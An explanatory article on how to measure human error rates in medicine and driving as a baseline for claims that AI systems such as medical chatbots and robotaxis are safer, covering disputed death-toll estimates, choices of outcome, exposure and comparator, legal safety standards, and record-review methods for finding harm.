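# Measuring human error as the baseline for claims that AI is safer

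## The argument that AI will be safer because people make mistakes

A human baseline is the rate at which people make errors or cause harm at a task, used as a comparison for an AI system. The comparison matters most where mistakes kill people, and the usual examples are medicine and driving. Doctors miss diagnoses, nurses give wrong doses, and drivers speed, drink and look at their phones. Supporters of AI often cite the resulting deaths as a reason to deploy it. Their case depends partly on how many people die this way, and the number for medicine is seriously disputed. Published estimates for US hospitals range from about 7,000 deaths a year to more than 250,000.

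The argument usually goes like this:

1. People doing the work today make mistakes that cause N deaths a year.
2. An AI system doing or checking the same work would make fewer mistakes, or less deadly ones.
3. Deploying the system would therefore prevent some of the N deaths.
4. Each year of delay lets those deaths happen, so nobody should wait for a system without faults.

Advocates of driverless cars argue that AI will be safer because people make mistakes, often citing a US statistic that attributes 94% of crashes to driver error. Supporters of medical AI have used driverless cars as an example. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* (2026), Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes state trials of AI prescribing, points to the robotaxis now running in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Meier adds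 that this took years of testing, which is a more patient position than the basic argument.

### Robert Pearl's case for patient chatbots

Robert Pearl, a former chief executive of The Permanente Medical Group, a large US physician group, made the medical argument in full in a 2026 article for Newsday. Pearl complains that federal policy has helped clinicians and hospitals use AI but neglected patients, who already ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their symptoms, drugs and test results. Pearl writes that caution might make sense if American medicine had superb outcomes, but estimates that misdiagnosis kills 400,000 people a year, preventable errors kill 250,000, and badly managed chronic illness kills 500,000 or more. Pearl concludes that the quickest way to save lives is to help patients use the chatbots they already have. Pearl says Congress and state governors should pay for access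 in homes, libraries and clinics, and federal health agencies should write plain guides to the tools. Under this proposal, chatbots would track blood pressure and blood sugar between appointments and advise a parent whose child runs a fever at night, but they would not replace clinicians.

The death figures support the claim that people do harm. For the claim that AI would do less, Pearl relies on a study in Nature Medicine that compared two AI tools built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The general-purpose models did as well or better. This result is useful for choosing between AI products, but because the study compared them only with each other, it doesn't show whether patients with a chatbot come to less harm than patients without one.

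Misdiagnosis is a kind of medical error, so adding 400,000 to 250,000 may count some deaths twice. Pearl's wording also varies. Pearl says in Newsday that people die "from misdiagnosis", but said in a keynote speech at Penn State College of Medicine that misdiagnoses "contribute to" about 400,000 deaths and a similar number of disabilities. A wrong diagnosis can contribute to a death that the right one would not have prevented. In The Fulcrum's *AI Could Save Thousands*, Pearl combines deaths and disabilities, saying that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans each year.

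### Who else uses the figures

People also cite similar numbers outside the debate on AI. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *‘Medical errors are the third leading cause of death’ and other statistics* traces that claim to a 2016 analysis in The BMJ, a medical journal, which estimated that errors cause at least 251,454 hospital deaths a year. Patient safety advocates and trial lawyers repeat the claim, and believers in alternative medicine use it against conventional medicine. The National Rifle Association has used inflated medical harm data to argue that malpractice is deadlier than gun accidents.

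AI companies also make the argument with a different figure. Doctronic runs a trial in Utah in which AI renews prescriptions. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year. Those deaths happen mostly because patients go without drugs, which is a different problem from doctors making mistakes.

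US health officials have mostly argued for medical AI on grounds other than human error. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for public comment on clinical AI, its notice in the Federal Register (2025) listed higher productivity, less burden, lower costs and better health as aims, but gave no count of deaths from error. At a June 2026 event on the responses, Mark Atalla, a deputy national coordinator for health IT, said the reason for the policy was "the cost and quality of care", according to the transcript, HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that other officials have cited chronic disease and the shortage of rural doctors.

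As commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration, Marty Makary argued for health AI in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, written with the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill. The piece discusses who should regulate the technology and doesn't mention deaths from error, even though Makary co-wrote the 2016 BMJ analysis that estimated their number.

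Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has come closer to Pearl's position. In September 2026 he said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). At the same event he passed on a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that it should be malpractice for a doctor to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. *Whopper of the Week* (Defend Public Health, 2026) recorded and criticized both remarks. Both are claims that AI knows more than doctors do, and neither is based on a death toll.

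### What the argument gets right

Pearl is right that perfection is the wrong standard. *What HBO's 'The Pitt' gets wrong about AI* discusses an episode of a television drama in which a hospital's AI note-taker gets a drug wrong and a doctor catches the mistake. Pearl objects that the episode treats clinicians as people who rarely err, and says the question is whether AI outperforms clinicians working alone. Suppose that staff cause ten deaths a year at some task, and that an AI system doing the same task would cause six. Refusing the system because of those six deaths would mean four more deaths a year. The six may be different patients from the ten, and their families may find a machine's mistake harder to forgive, but a regulator who looks only at the six ignores the ten deaths that staff cause without the system.

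Pearl makes this argument in The Fulcrum with a thought experiment. Americans travel only on foot or on horseback, and 100,000 of them die each year because help comes too late. Then they learn that cars will arrive within three years. Pearl suggests that the country's leaders would build roads rather than wait for cars to become risk-free, which is probably right. But the thought experiment assumes that cars lower the death toll overall, and whether AI would do so is still in question. Real cars also caused deaths of their own, tens of thousands a year on US roads.

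### Errors, adverse events and preventable deaths

Much of the confusion over N comes from using one word for several things. An invented hospital with 1,000 admissions helps to separate them. The admissions are the exposure, which is the amount of activity in which harm could occur. For driving, the exposure is usually measured in miles.

During the 1,000 admissions, staff make 120 medical errors. A medical error is a plan that was wrong or that staff did not carry out as intended, whether or not it did harm. Most of the 120 errors are harmless, as when a tablet arrives two hours late or a pharmacist spots the wrong dose, but 15 harm the patient. Medical care harms another 25 patients without any error, as when someone with no known allergy reacts badly to the right antibiotic. The hospital therefore has 40 adverse events, which are harms caused by medical care rather than by the illness,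 with or without an error.

Twenty of the 1,000 patients die, most of them from the disease that brought them in. Three of the 20 had an error in their care. Reviewers decide that better care would, more likely than not, have prevented one of those three deaths, so they classify it as preventable. The other two patients would probably have died anyway. A researcher who counts every death with an error in the chart will therefore report three times as many deaths as one who counts only preventable deaths.

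A rate is harm divided by exposure, such as one preventable death per 1,000 admissions. A burden is the total harm in a population, usually over a year. A hospital that admits 30,000 patients a year at that rate has a burden of 30 preventable deaths. A bigger hospital with 90,000 admissions and 45 preventable deaths has a larger burden but half the rate, so it is safer if the patients are similar.

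### What the argument still needs

Pearl's figures of 400,000 and 250,000 are burdens, meaning total amounts of harm. They show that the problem is large enough to justify looking for remedies, but not how often doctors make mistakes, which depends on how many patients they saw and how sick those patients were. A burden also can't be compared with an AI system's record. A chatbot linked to a handful of deaths might be very safe, or it might have answered few dangerous questions. Showing that AI errs less often requires error rates for both AI and people doing the same kind of work.

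It also needs an addressable share, the part of the burden that a given system could in principle prevent. The BMJ estimate of 250,000 concerns deaths in hospital. Pearl's Newsday proposals concern people at home with a phone, and a chatbot that helps someone manage high blood pressure does not prevent a surgeon's slip or an infected catheter. It might keep some people out of hospital, but that benefit needs a separate estimate. In the Penn State speech, Pearl does suggest video systems for hospitals that would watch clinicians at work and warn them before they make an error. Each tool has its own addressable share, which is smaller than the full 250,000.

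AI also adds harms of its own. Several studies have found that AI alone beats doctors at critical decisions, but Perrone (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*, notes that they generally gave the AI a detailed written case, much like an exam question. Real patients often leave out important details, and chatbots often mix good and bad advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes an Oxford experiment in which about 1,200 volunteers read medical scenarios and then consulted chatbots as if they were the patients. The volunteers reached the right condition in 34% of these consultations, and the chatbots were essentially no better than Google at guiding them to the right decision. The models were older than today's, so the 34% does not measure current performance, but the experiment did test what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem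 themselves, which exam-style cases leave out.

Medical Economics (2026) describes a lawsuit that shows what such a harm might look like. A man with groin pain asked ChatGPT whether to go to the hospital, and according to the complaint, it told him the pain was very likely minor. Hours later he was in intensive care with clots in both lungs. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care. These are allegations, and a single case doesn't show how often this happens. But if a chatbot talks people out of seeking care, any resulting deaths belong in the calculation, and so do any that follow if clinicians lose skill by relying on software.

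Put together, the calculation is:

net lives saved = burden × addressable share × fraction of those deaths that the AI prevents − new deaths that the AI causes

### How far apart the estimates are

Advocates usually offer a number only for the burden in that calculation, and published estimates for US hospitals vary widely. The best known are the BMJ analysis and a 1999 estimate by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body. The lowest come from a 2020 meta-analysis by Yale University researchers, which pooled earlier studies. The right-hand column converts each burden to a rough rate, assuming 35 million hospital admissions a year.

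| Estimated deaths a year | Source | Deaths per 1,000 admissions |
|---|---|---|
| About 7,000 | Yale meta-analysis, 2020, only patients with more than three months to live | 0.2 |
| About 22,000 | Yale meta-analysis, 2020, all patients | 0.6 |
| 44,000 to 98,000 | Institute of Medicine, 1999 | 1.3 to 2.8 |
| About 251,000 | BMJ analysis, 2016 | 7.2 |

The largest figure in the table is about 35 times the smallest, and even the two that cover all patients in the most recent studies differ more than elevenfold. Researchers disagreed about which deaths better care would have prevented, and they extrapolated from different samples. The Association of Health Care Journalists also lists a 2013 paper that put the toll above 400,000, and reviews from Norway and the United Kingdom whose rates would mean 25,000 to 30,000 deaths a year in a country the size of the United States. Pearl's estimate of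 400,000 deaths from misdiagnosis is separate and includes care outside hospitals.

Whether a system looks worth deploying can depend on which of these numbers is used. Suppose an AI tool could address 20% of preventable hospital deaths, prevents a quarter of those, and causes 2,000 new deaths a year. If there are 251,000 preventable deaths a year, the tool prevents about 12,500 of them, for a net gain of about 10,500 lives. If there are 22,000, it prevents 1,100, for a net loss of 900 lives a year.

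## Choosing the outcome, the exposure and the human to compare with

The tool in the last example either prevented deaths or added to them, depending on which death count was used. Even with an agreed count, people can be compared with an AI system only if both rates measure the same thing. Before gathering any data, researchers need to decide which outcome to count, what exposure to divide it by, which patients or roads to include, and which humans to measure. A researcher who has already seen the results can often find one combination of these choices that favors the AI and another that favors the people.

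### Errors, injuries, deaths or years of life

In *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit*, researchers reviewed 4,942 medication orders and found 492 errors. They judged that 113 events could have injured a patient and counted eight actual injuries from drugs. There was about one error per 10 orders and about one injury per 600.

An AI system could do better than staff on one of these measures and worse on the other. Suppose staff make 100 errors in 1,000 orders, two of which injure patients, while the AI makes 60 errors, four of which injure patients. The AI makes 40% fewer errors but injures twice as many patients. This can easily happen if the AI always fills in the date and the units but sometimes misses a dangerous allergy.

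Counting deaths avoids that problem but treats every death alike. Suppose staff errors kill ten people who each had six months to live, while an AI's errors kill two people who each had 40 years. The AI causes a fifth as many deaths, but its errors take 80 years of life and the staff's take five. In a real example, leaving out patients with three months or less to live cuts the Yale meta-analysis's death toll by about two-thirds. Some people object to counting years of life lost because it gives less weight to the old and the very sick.

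The choice of outcome also changes the result for driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers do, and 92% fewer with a serious injury or worse. By those figures, its cars have 18% of the human rate of crashes with any injury and 8%, less than half that, of the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse.

If the argument for a system is that it will save lives, the natural outcome to measure is deaths. But deaths are rare, so a study may need a very large number of cases to detect a difference. Researchers often count errors instead because errors are common, but they should then give some evidence that fewer errors would mean fewer deaths.

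### Per order, per patient or per mile

Two studies of hospital prescribing show how much the choice of exposure matters. *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, a study of UK hospitals, found errors in 36% of patients' charts and 7.5% of prescribed items. In *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay*, pharmacists found new errors in 36% of hospital stays but only 0.9% of order lines. The two studies have the same error rate when errors are counted by patient, but the first study's rate is about eight times the second's when they are counted by order.

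Much of the gap comes from differences in how much was prescribed for each patient. The UK charts had about nine items each, while the pharmacists reviewed about 59 order lines per stay and counted an error only the first time they found it. An AI that got 3% of orders wrong would have a lower error rate than the doctors in the UK study but a much higher one than the doctors in the other study.

Measuring errors per order doesn't work for an AI that writes prescriptions if the AI also changes the number of orders. A system that halves the error rate per order but prescribes twice as many drugs exposes each patient to as many errors as before. A rate per mile has a similar weakness for robotaxis, because it doesn't show that the service adds miles by driving empty between fares. A rate per passenger trip would include the risk from those empty miles.

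Some published counts have no usable exposure. *Prevalence, contributing factors, and interventions to reduce medication errors*, a review of outpatient care, includes one study that reported 2,073 prescribing errors without a denominator. In the other studies, prescribing error rates ranged from 0% to 91% of medications. Similarly, US companies must report driverless crashes but not the miles driven, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, an insurers' research institute. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

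### Easy cases and hard ones

In the UK prescribing study, doctors at teaching hospitals made errors in 9.3% of items, compared with 5.3% at district general hospitals. We can't tell from these rates whether the teaching hospitals had worse prescribers or sicker patients on more complicated drugs.

Differences in difficulty can even reverse a comparison. In this invented example the AI is worse than the staff at both kinds of order:

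| | Staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on simple orders | 2% | 3% |
| Error rate on complex orders | 10% | 12% |
| Share of orders that are simple | 50% | 90% |
| Overall error rate | 6% | 3.9% |

The AI looks better overall because the hospital gives it mostly simple orders. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The remedy is to compare performance under similar conditions, for example by matching miles by road type. In Waymo's own results, the reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco and 64% in Los Angeles, so an average over all its cities would not tell a resident of Los Angeles what to expect.

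### Which human?

The comparator is the particular people, tools and working conditions that the AI is compared with. At least six choices are reasonable, and the right one depends on what would happen without the AI.

**The average person.** Average driving includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If robotaxis replace a cross-section of all driving, the harm they would remove is the harm caused by average driving. Waymo's best-known results use this kind of comparison. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles.

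The average crash rate may describe hardly any drivers. Suppose that careful drivers crash once per million miles, and that impaired or distracted drivers, who cover 10% of the miles, crash ten times per million. The average is 1.9 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would cut crashes by about a fifth if it replaced all drivers. But if only the careful drivers switched, crashes on their miles would rise by half.

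Comparing the machine with **a competent and careful person** protects the sober driver in that example. It also fits the common moral intuition that a machine, which can't get drunk, deserves no credit for driving better than a drunk person. But police records don't list careful drivers' miles separately, so engineers have to simulate such a driver. Waymo (2022) built a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger, and said that this driver "simply does not exist in the human population". In simulated collisions, Waymo's system consistently did better than the model.

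Engineers can make such a model stricter or more lenient by adjusting how fast the imaginary driver responds. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) likens this to choosing a percentile of human drivers. The phrase "better than a careful driver" therefore means little until the developer discloses the setting.

**The best expert.** Some people think AI should be held to the standard of the best doctor, because a hospital can run the same software on every ward but can't put its best doctor on every ward. Anyone who says that AI is better than any doctor, as Kennedy came close to doing, also has to compare it with the best. For a decision about deployment, though, the best expert is often someone the patient would never have seen. In the UK study, consultants wrote only 3% of the prescribed items, while doctors in their first year of training wrote 52%.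 Consultants made errors in 6.3% of the items they prescribed, and doctors in their second year of training in 8.6%. An AI with an error rate of 7.5% would do better than the second-year doctors but worse than the consultants, if their orders were equally hard.

The AI can be compared with a person who has today's tools. Doctors have drug references and dosing software, and many drivers have automatic braking. Testing doctors without those tools makes the AI look better than it would in practice. Crash rates that include 20-year-old cars are little help to a buyer choosing between a new driverless car and a new ordinary one.

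A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse usually care for a patient together and check one another's work. If an AI would replace the whole team, including these checks, it should be compared with the whole team.

**No help at all.** When a child runs a fever at night and no clinic or nurse line is available, the parent's alternative to Pearl's chatbot is guessing or a web search. Even a mediocre system might help there. There is no doctor's error rate to compare with, so the study has to compare how patients fare with and without the chatbot. This comparison stops applying when people use the chatbot instead of a doctor they could have seen. The man in the ChatGPT lawsuit was deciding whether to go to a hospital, so his alternative was hospital care.

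### What the law means by as safe as a human

Waymo's engineers conceded in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that "at least as safe as a human driver" is very hard to define and measure, and they thought passing an ordinary driving test would be too low a bar. Governments have still had to choose a standard.

The Ethics Commission appointed by Germany's transport minister concluded in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition it called a "positive balance of risks". It did not specify that the comparison should be with a careful driver. The commission accepted that some crashes would remain, and added that introducing the technology may be an ethical duty if it can prevent harm.

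But the commission held that protecting individuals comes before utilitarian considerations, so it did not want regulators simply to add up casualties. It thought programming cars to minimize the number of victims could be justifiable if this lowered the risk to every road user equally, and compared this to vaccination, where nobody knows beforehand whom the vaccine will harm. The same reasoning in licensing would count against a car that lowers total casualties but makes careful drivers less safe.

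British law sets two tests. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires ministers to write principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and at making British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. A car could drive well enough to pass the first test but fail the second if it drew passengers off trains and buses and so added traffic.

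The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards for the first test: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Ministers chose the competent and careful driver in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft published that June. They reasoned that this standard is stricter than the average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, and that nobody has defined a higher one. They also feared that requiring more would delay the safety benefits.

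The draft implies that any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in places and circumstances like those where the car will operate. A figure for all drivers in Phoenix would not meet that description. The UK government declined to set a numerical target, because British trials are too small to show a statistically significant difference and police collision records have gaps. Officials would instead judge behavior, such as how a car anticipates hazards and treats cyclists. Ministers expect good behavior to reduce casualties, and they must check each year whether it has. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the secondary legislation.

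In June 2026 a UN forum approved rules that use nearly the same words, requiring a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. They are not yet in force. On July 30 the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying agreement that the draft, Regulation 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

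Regulators are still working out what the phrase means. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt its official guidance in March 2027, after the regulation is due to start. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes a British proposal that each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, using either a simulated driver or a list of behaviors. The Dutch vehicle authority has considered a much higher standard for lane-keeping systems, that of a driver good enough to train as a driving examiner.

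Regulation 157, an older UN rule on automated lane keeping, shows what can go wrong when regulators turn the phrase into numbers. It contains two models of a "competent and careful" driver. In the first, the driver notices another car cutting in when that car strays more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. In the second, the driver brakes in proportion to the threat.

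Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, tested both simulated drivers in 38 real near-crashes on US roads. The human drivers had braked in time in all 38. The first model crashed in three, and in most of the others it braked later than the human had or not at all, so a car could match this model and still be worse than an attentive person. The second never crashed but braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, and the researchers thought it might be too cautious. The humans were bound to have a perfect record because the study included only near-crashes, but that probably made little difference, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes.

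Some critics want a higher standard. *Ten Times Safer*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes that driverless cars be ten times safer than people overall and no worse in any setting where they operate. The second condition would stop a company from hiding poor performance in one neighborhood behind a good average. The article argues against the "competent and careful" standard by citing more than 40,000 US road deaths in 2023. But that toll includes deaths caused by drunk and reckless drivers, so it reflects average driving and provides little evidence about careful drivers.

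### One person's slips and the whole system's errors

Hospitals expect people to make mistakes and employ others to catch them. A doctor's slip rate is the share of orders the doctor gets wrong. The system's error rate is the share still wrong when they reach the patient, after colleagues, pharmacists and alarms have had a chance to intervene:

system error rate = slip rate × (1 − share of slips caught)

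Suppose a doctor gets 5% of orders wrong and the hospital's checks catch 80% of those, so 1% of orders reach patients with a mistake. If an AI gets 2% of orders wrong, a company could truthfully advertise that it makes 60% fewer errors than physicians. But a hospital that used it to replace both the physician and the checks would double the errors reaching patients, from 1% of orders to 2%.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the checks catch. *Errors and omissions in hospital prescriptions* cites earlier research in which staff could intercept 48% of prescribing errors but only 2% of errors in giving the drugs. The table applies those shares to the invented 5% slip rate.

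| Share of slips caught | Human errors reaching patients, per 1,000 orders | Unchecked AI errors, per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 20 |
| 48% | 26 | 20 |
| 2% | 49 | 20 |

With these numbers, the AI does better whenever checks catch less than 60% of slips. Some hospitals catch almost none. *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward*, a study at an Ethiopian hospital, found that nearly 98% of errors went uncaught. Adopting the same AI might therefore be a mistake in one hospital and a large improvement in another.

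A sensible hospital would apply its existing checks to the AI as well. If pharmacists caught 80% of the AI's errors too, 0.4% of orders would reach patients with an error. But pharmacists have learned to spot the mistakes that doctors make, and an AI's mistakes may look different. Pharmacists would have to catch at least half of the AI's mistakes for the AI and the checks together to match the 1% that the doctor and the checks achieve. Staff may also get worse at checking once they rely on the AI.

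Crash statistics for driving already measure the whole system, including how other road users react to a driver's fault. When one driver cuts in dangerously, another usually brakes or swerves, which is why only three of the 685 events in the near-crash research were crashes. Comparing an AI's driving faults with people's crashes would be unfair to the AI, because most human faults don't lead to a crash.

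Waymo's result, as Quartz reports it, can serve as an example of a claim that settles all four choices: on the mapped city streets where they operate, Waymo's cars have 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries per mile than the ordinary mix of human drivers on the same routes. The general template is:

*On [these cases, of this difficulty], [this AI system, with these checks] causes [this outcome] X times per [unit of exposure], compared with Y times for [these people, with these tools and checks].*

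## Finding the harm that human error causes

To fill in the human side of that template, researchers must first find the harm, and no hospital keeps a complete list of the patients its care has injured. Staff may not notice an injury, or may blame it on the illness, and they don't record everything they do notice. Researchers have to search whatever evidence remains, and the number of injuries they find depends on where they look and what they agree to count.

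### Two-stage record review

Most of the well-known rates of harm from medical care come from teams of nurses and doctors who read old medical records. Later studies followed the method of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which took a random sample of 30,121 stays at 51 New York hospitals in 1984. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) describes the method's two stages. Nurses first checked each record for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned readmission or an infection caught in hospital, and excluded the records that had none. Two doctors then read each remaining record and judged whether medical care had injured the patient. An injury counted as an adverse event only if it lengthened the stay, left the patient disabled at discharge or killed the patient. The doctors found adverse events in 1,133 patients, or 3.8%.

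The nurses' screen saves the doctors a lot of reading, but it misses patients whose injuries left none of the warning signs. A method's sensitivity is the share of real cases it finds. Gutiérrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson put the Harvard screen's average sensitivity at about 84% in *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* (2025), though only three studies had measured it. The "real" cases in such tests are usually those found by a fuller reading of the record, so the tests don't count an injury as missed if nobody recorded it.

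De Vries and colleagues combined eight studies that used two-stage review, with 74,485 records from five countries. The median rate of adverse events was 9.2% of admissions, with a range from 3.2% in Utah and Colorado to 16.6% in Australia. Reviewers judged a median of 43.5% of the events preventable.

Some of that spread probably comes from how sure the doctors had to be that care had caused the injury. In most of the studies, they rated that likelihood on a six-point scale. Four studies counted only injuries that scored at least 4. The Australian and New Zealand studies counted injuries that scored 2 or more, and they reported the two highest rates of the eight, 16.6% and 12.9%.

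### Trigger tools and discharge codes

The Global Trigger Tool is a quicker form of record review from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US patient safety organization. Nurses or pharmacists scan the record for "triggers", such as a dose of an antidote, a sudden order to stop a drug or an abnormal blood test. When they find one, they check the record to see whether care harmed the patient, and a doctor confirms the result. The tool counts milder harm than the Harvard method does, including any physical injury that needs extra monitoring or treatment.

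Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, tried three methods of finding adverse events on the same 795 admissions to three US hospitals. At one hospital they also had a team read everything available on each patient, as a standard for measuring the methods' sensitivity.

| Method | Adverse events found | Per 100 admissions | Share of injured patients found at one hospital |
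|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 44.5 | 94.9% |
| Automated check of discharge codes | 35 | 4.4 | 5.8% |
| Voluntary staff reports | 4 | 0.5 | 0% |

All three hospitals had invested heavily in safety, so their reporting systems were probably better than most. The institute that developed the tool paid for part of the study, and all the authors had ties to the institute, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it. The tool had no such lead for fatal events, since it and the discharge codes each found four.

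Triggers also miss some harm. In *Detection of adverse events in older adults undergoing surgery* (2025), 60 of 348 adverse events had no trigger, including 25 disturbances of the body's salts and 15 infections. Results also vary widely. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) pooled 54 studies and found an average of 30 adverse events per 100 admissions, but calculated that a new study could plausibly find anywhere from 5 to 165. Differences in patients, hospitals and study methods accounted for some of that range, and many studies didn't report basic details, such as whether they counted harm that appeared after discharge.

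### Staff reports, complaints and malpractice claims

Staff reports, patient complaints and malpractice claims are easy to count because hospitals already collect them. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) searched these sources for 498 adverse events that record review had found in 14 Dutch hospitals. Only 18 of the events appeared in any of them. Staff had reported ten and patients or their relatives nine, with one event reported by both.

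Malpractice claims did worst, with only three coming from patients in the sample of 5,375 records. Some claims may have arrived after the one-year study period. The Dutch also rarely sue, so claims might cover more harm in the United States. But patients in any country won't sue over an injury if they don't know that care caused it.

Adding up reports would not count the harm either, because most reports are about something else. Of the 348 patients in the Dutch sample with a report or complaint, only 16 had one that matched an adverse event in their record. According to earlier research, the reasons staff don't report incidents include fear of discipline and lack of time. Doctors also tend to discuss surgical complications at their own meetings and don't think of them as incidents to report.

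US government investigators have found similar gaps among patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), estimated that incident reports captured 14% of harm events. For a 2025 report, the inspector general asked hospitals about specific harm events that its own reviewers had found. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that, of 266 such events, hospitals had no record of 49% in their reporting or surveillance systems, and investigators couldn't tell for another 16%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the later report also counted events captured by other kinds of surveillance. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events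 to be harm.

### Autopsies and direct observation

An autopsy can reveal a mistake that the doctors never suspected and so didn't record. *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* covers 2,076 patients who died over 14 years. Pathologists autopsied 289 of them (14%) and found major diagnostic errors in 30% of those, or about 87 patients.

It is hard to say what those 87 patients imply about the other deaths. Counting only the errors that pathologists found gives a rate of 4% of all deaths, but this assumes that doctors diagnosed every unexamined patient correctly. Applying the 30% to everyone gives about 620 patients, which is too many if doctors mostly asked for autopsies when a death puzzled them. More autopsies would narrow the range, but autopsies are rare. According to *AGREEMENT BETWEEN CLINICAL AND ANATOMOPATHOLOGICAL DIAGNOSES IN PEDIATRIC INTENSIVE CARE*, the recommended minimum for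 teaching hospitals is 25% of deaths, and many perform autopsies on only about 10% or fewer.

Researchers can also watch care on the ward, for example by comparing each drug a nurse gives with the doctor's order. Classen and colleagues note that direct observation consistently finds more adverse events than record review, because staff don't document them all. But observation is expensive, and people may take more care when someone is watching. An observer also won't see an injury that appears a week later. Observation therefore works better for common errors, such as wrong doses, than for deaths.

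### Diagnostic errors in the sickest patients

Even a careful review gives a misleading baseline if people apply its result to the wrong patients. Andrew Auerbach of the University of California, San Francisco, led a review of diagnostic errors, which Colliver (2024) describes in *Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults*. The researchers randomly selected 2,428 patients from more than 24,000 adults at 29 US academic medical centers who had died in hospital or moved to intensive care after admission. Two trained physicians read each record, and a third settled disagreements. They found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 550 patients (23%) and judged that it had harmed 436 (about 18% of the sample). Among the 1,863 patients who died, they thought a diagnostic error had contributed to 121 deaths, or about one in 15.

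The 23% is likely to be higher than the rate for hospital patients in general, because all of these patients had deteriorated and a missed diagnosis can cause that. The study "does not tell us the overall frequency of diagnostic errors in the hospital", its senior author, Jeffrey Schnipper, said in a release from Brigham and Women's Hospital.

Dalal, Plombon and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, show how to estimate an overall rate from a sample that over-represents high-risk patients. At one hospital, they reviewed every general-medicine patient who moved to intensive care, but only 2.4% of those with no sign of high risk. They then weighted the results so that each low-risk patient they reviewed counted as about 42 patients. They estimated that 7.2% of all general-medicine patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error, compared with 18% in Auerbach's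 sample.

Estimates vary by setting and reviewer. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a Swiss study of ordinary medical inpatients, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 15% and harmful ones in 12%. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports missed chances to diagnose in 4.3% of consultations with English family doctors. An AI system for family doctors should be compared with a baseline of about 4.3%, since the hospital rates involve sicker patients and count errors over a whole stay.

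### How a better search raises the baseline

The 795 admissions in the trigger-tool comparison had 0.5 adverse events per 100 when counted from staff reports and 44.5 when counted with the trigger tool. If a hospital uses the trigger tool before introducing an AI system and staff reports afterward, recorded harm will fall by about 99% even if the care doesn't change. If the hospital instead compares old staff reports with a detailed computer log of the AI's actions, the AI will look dangerous. A fair comparison needs to use the same method to look for harm with and without the AI.

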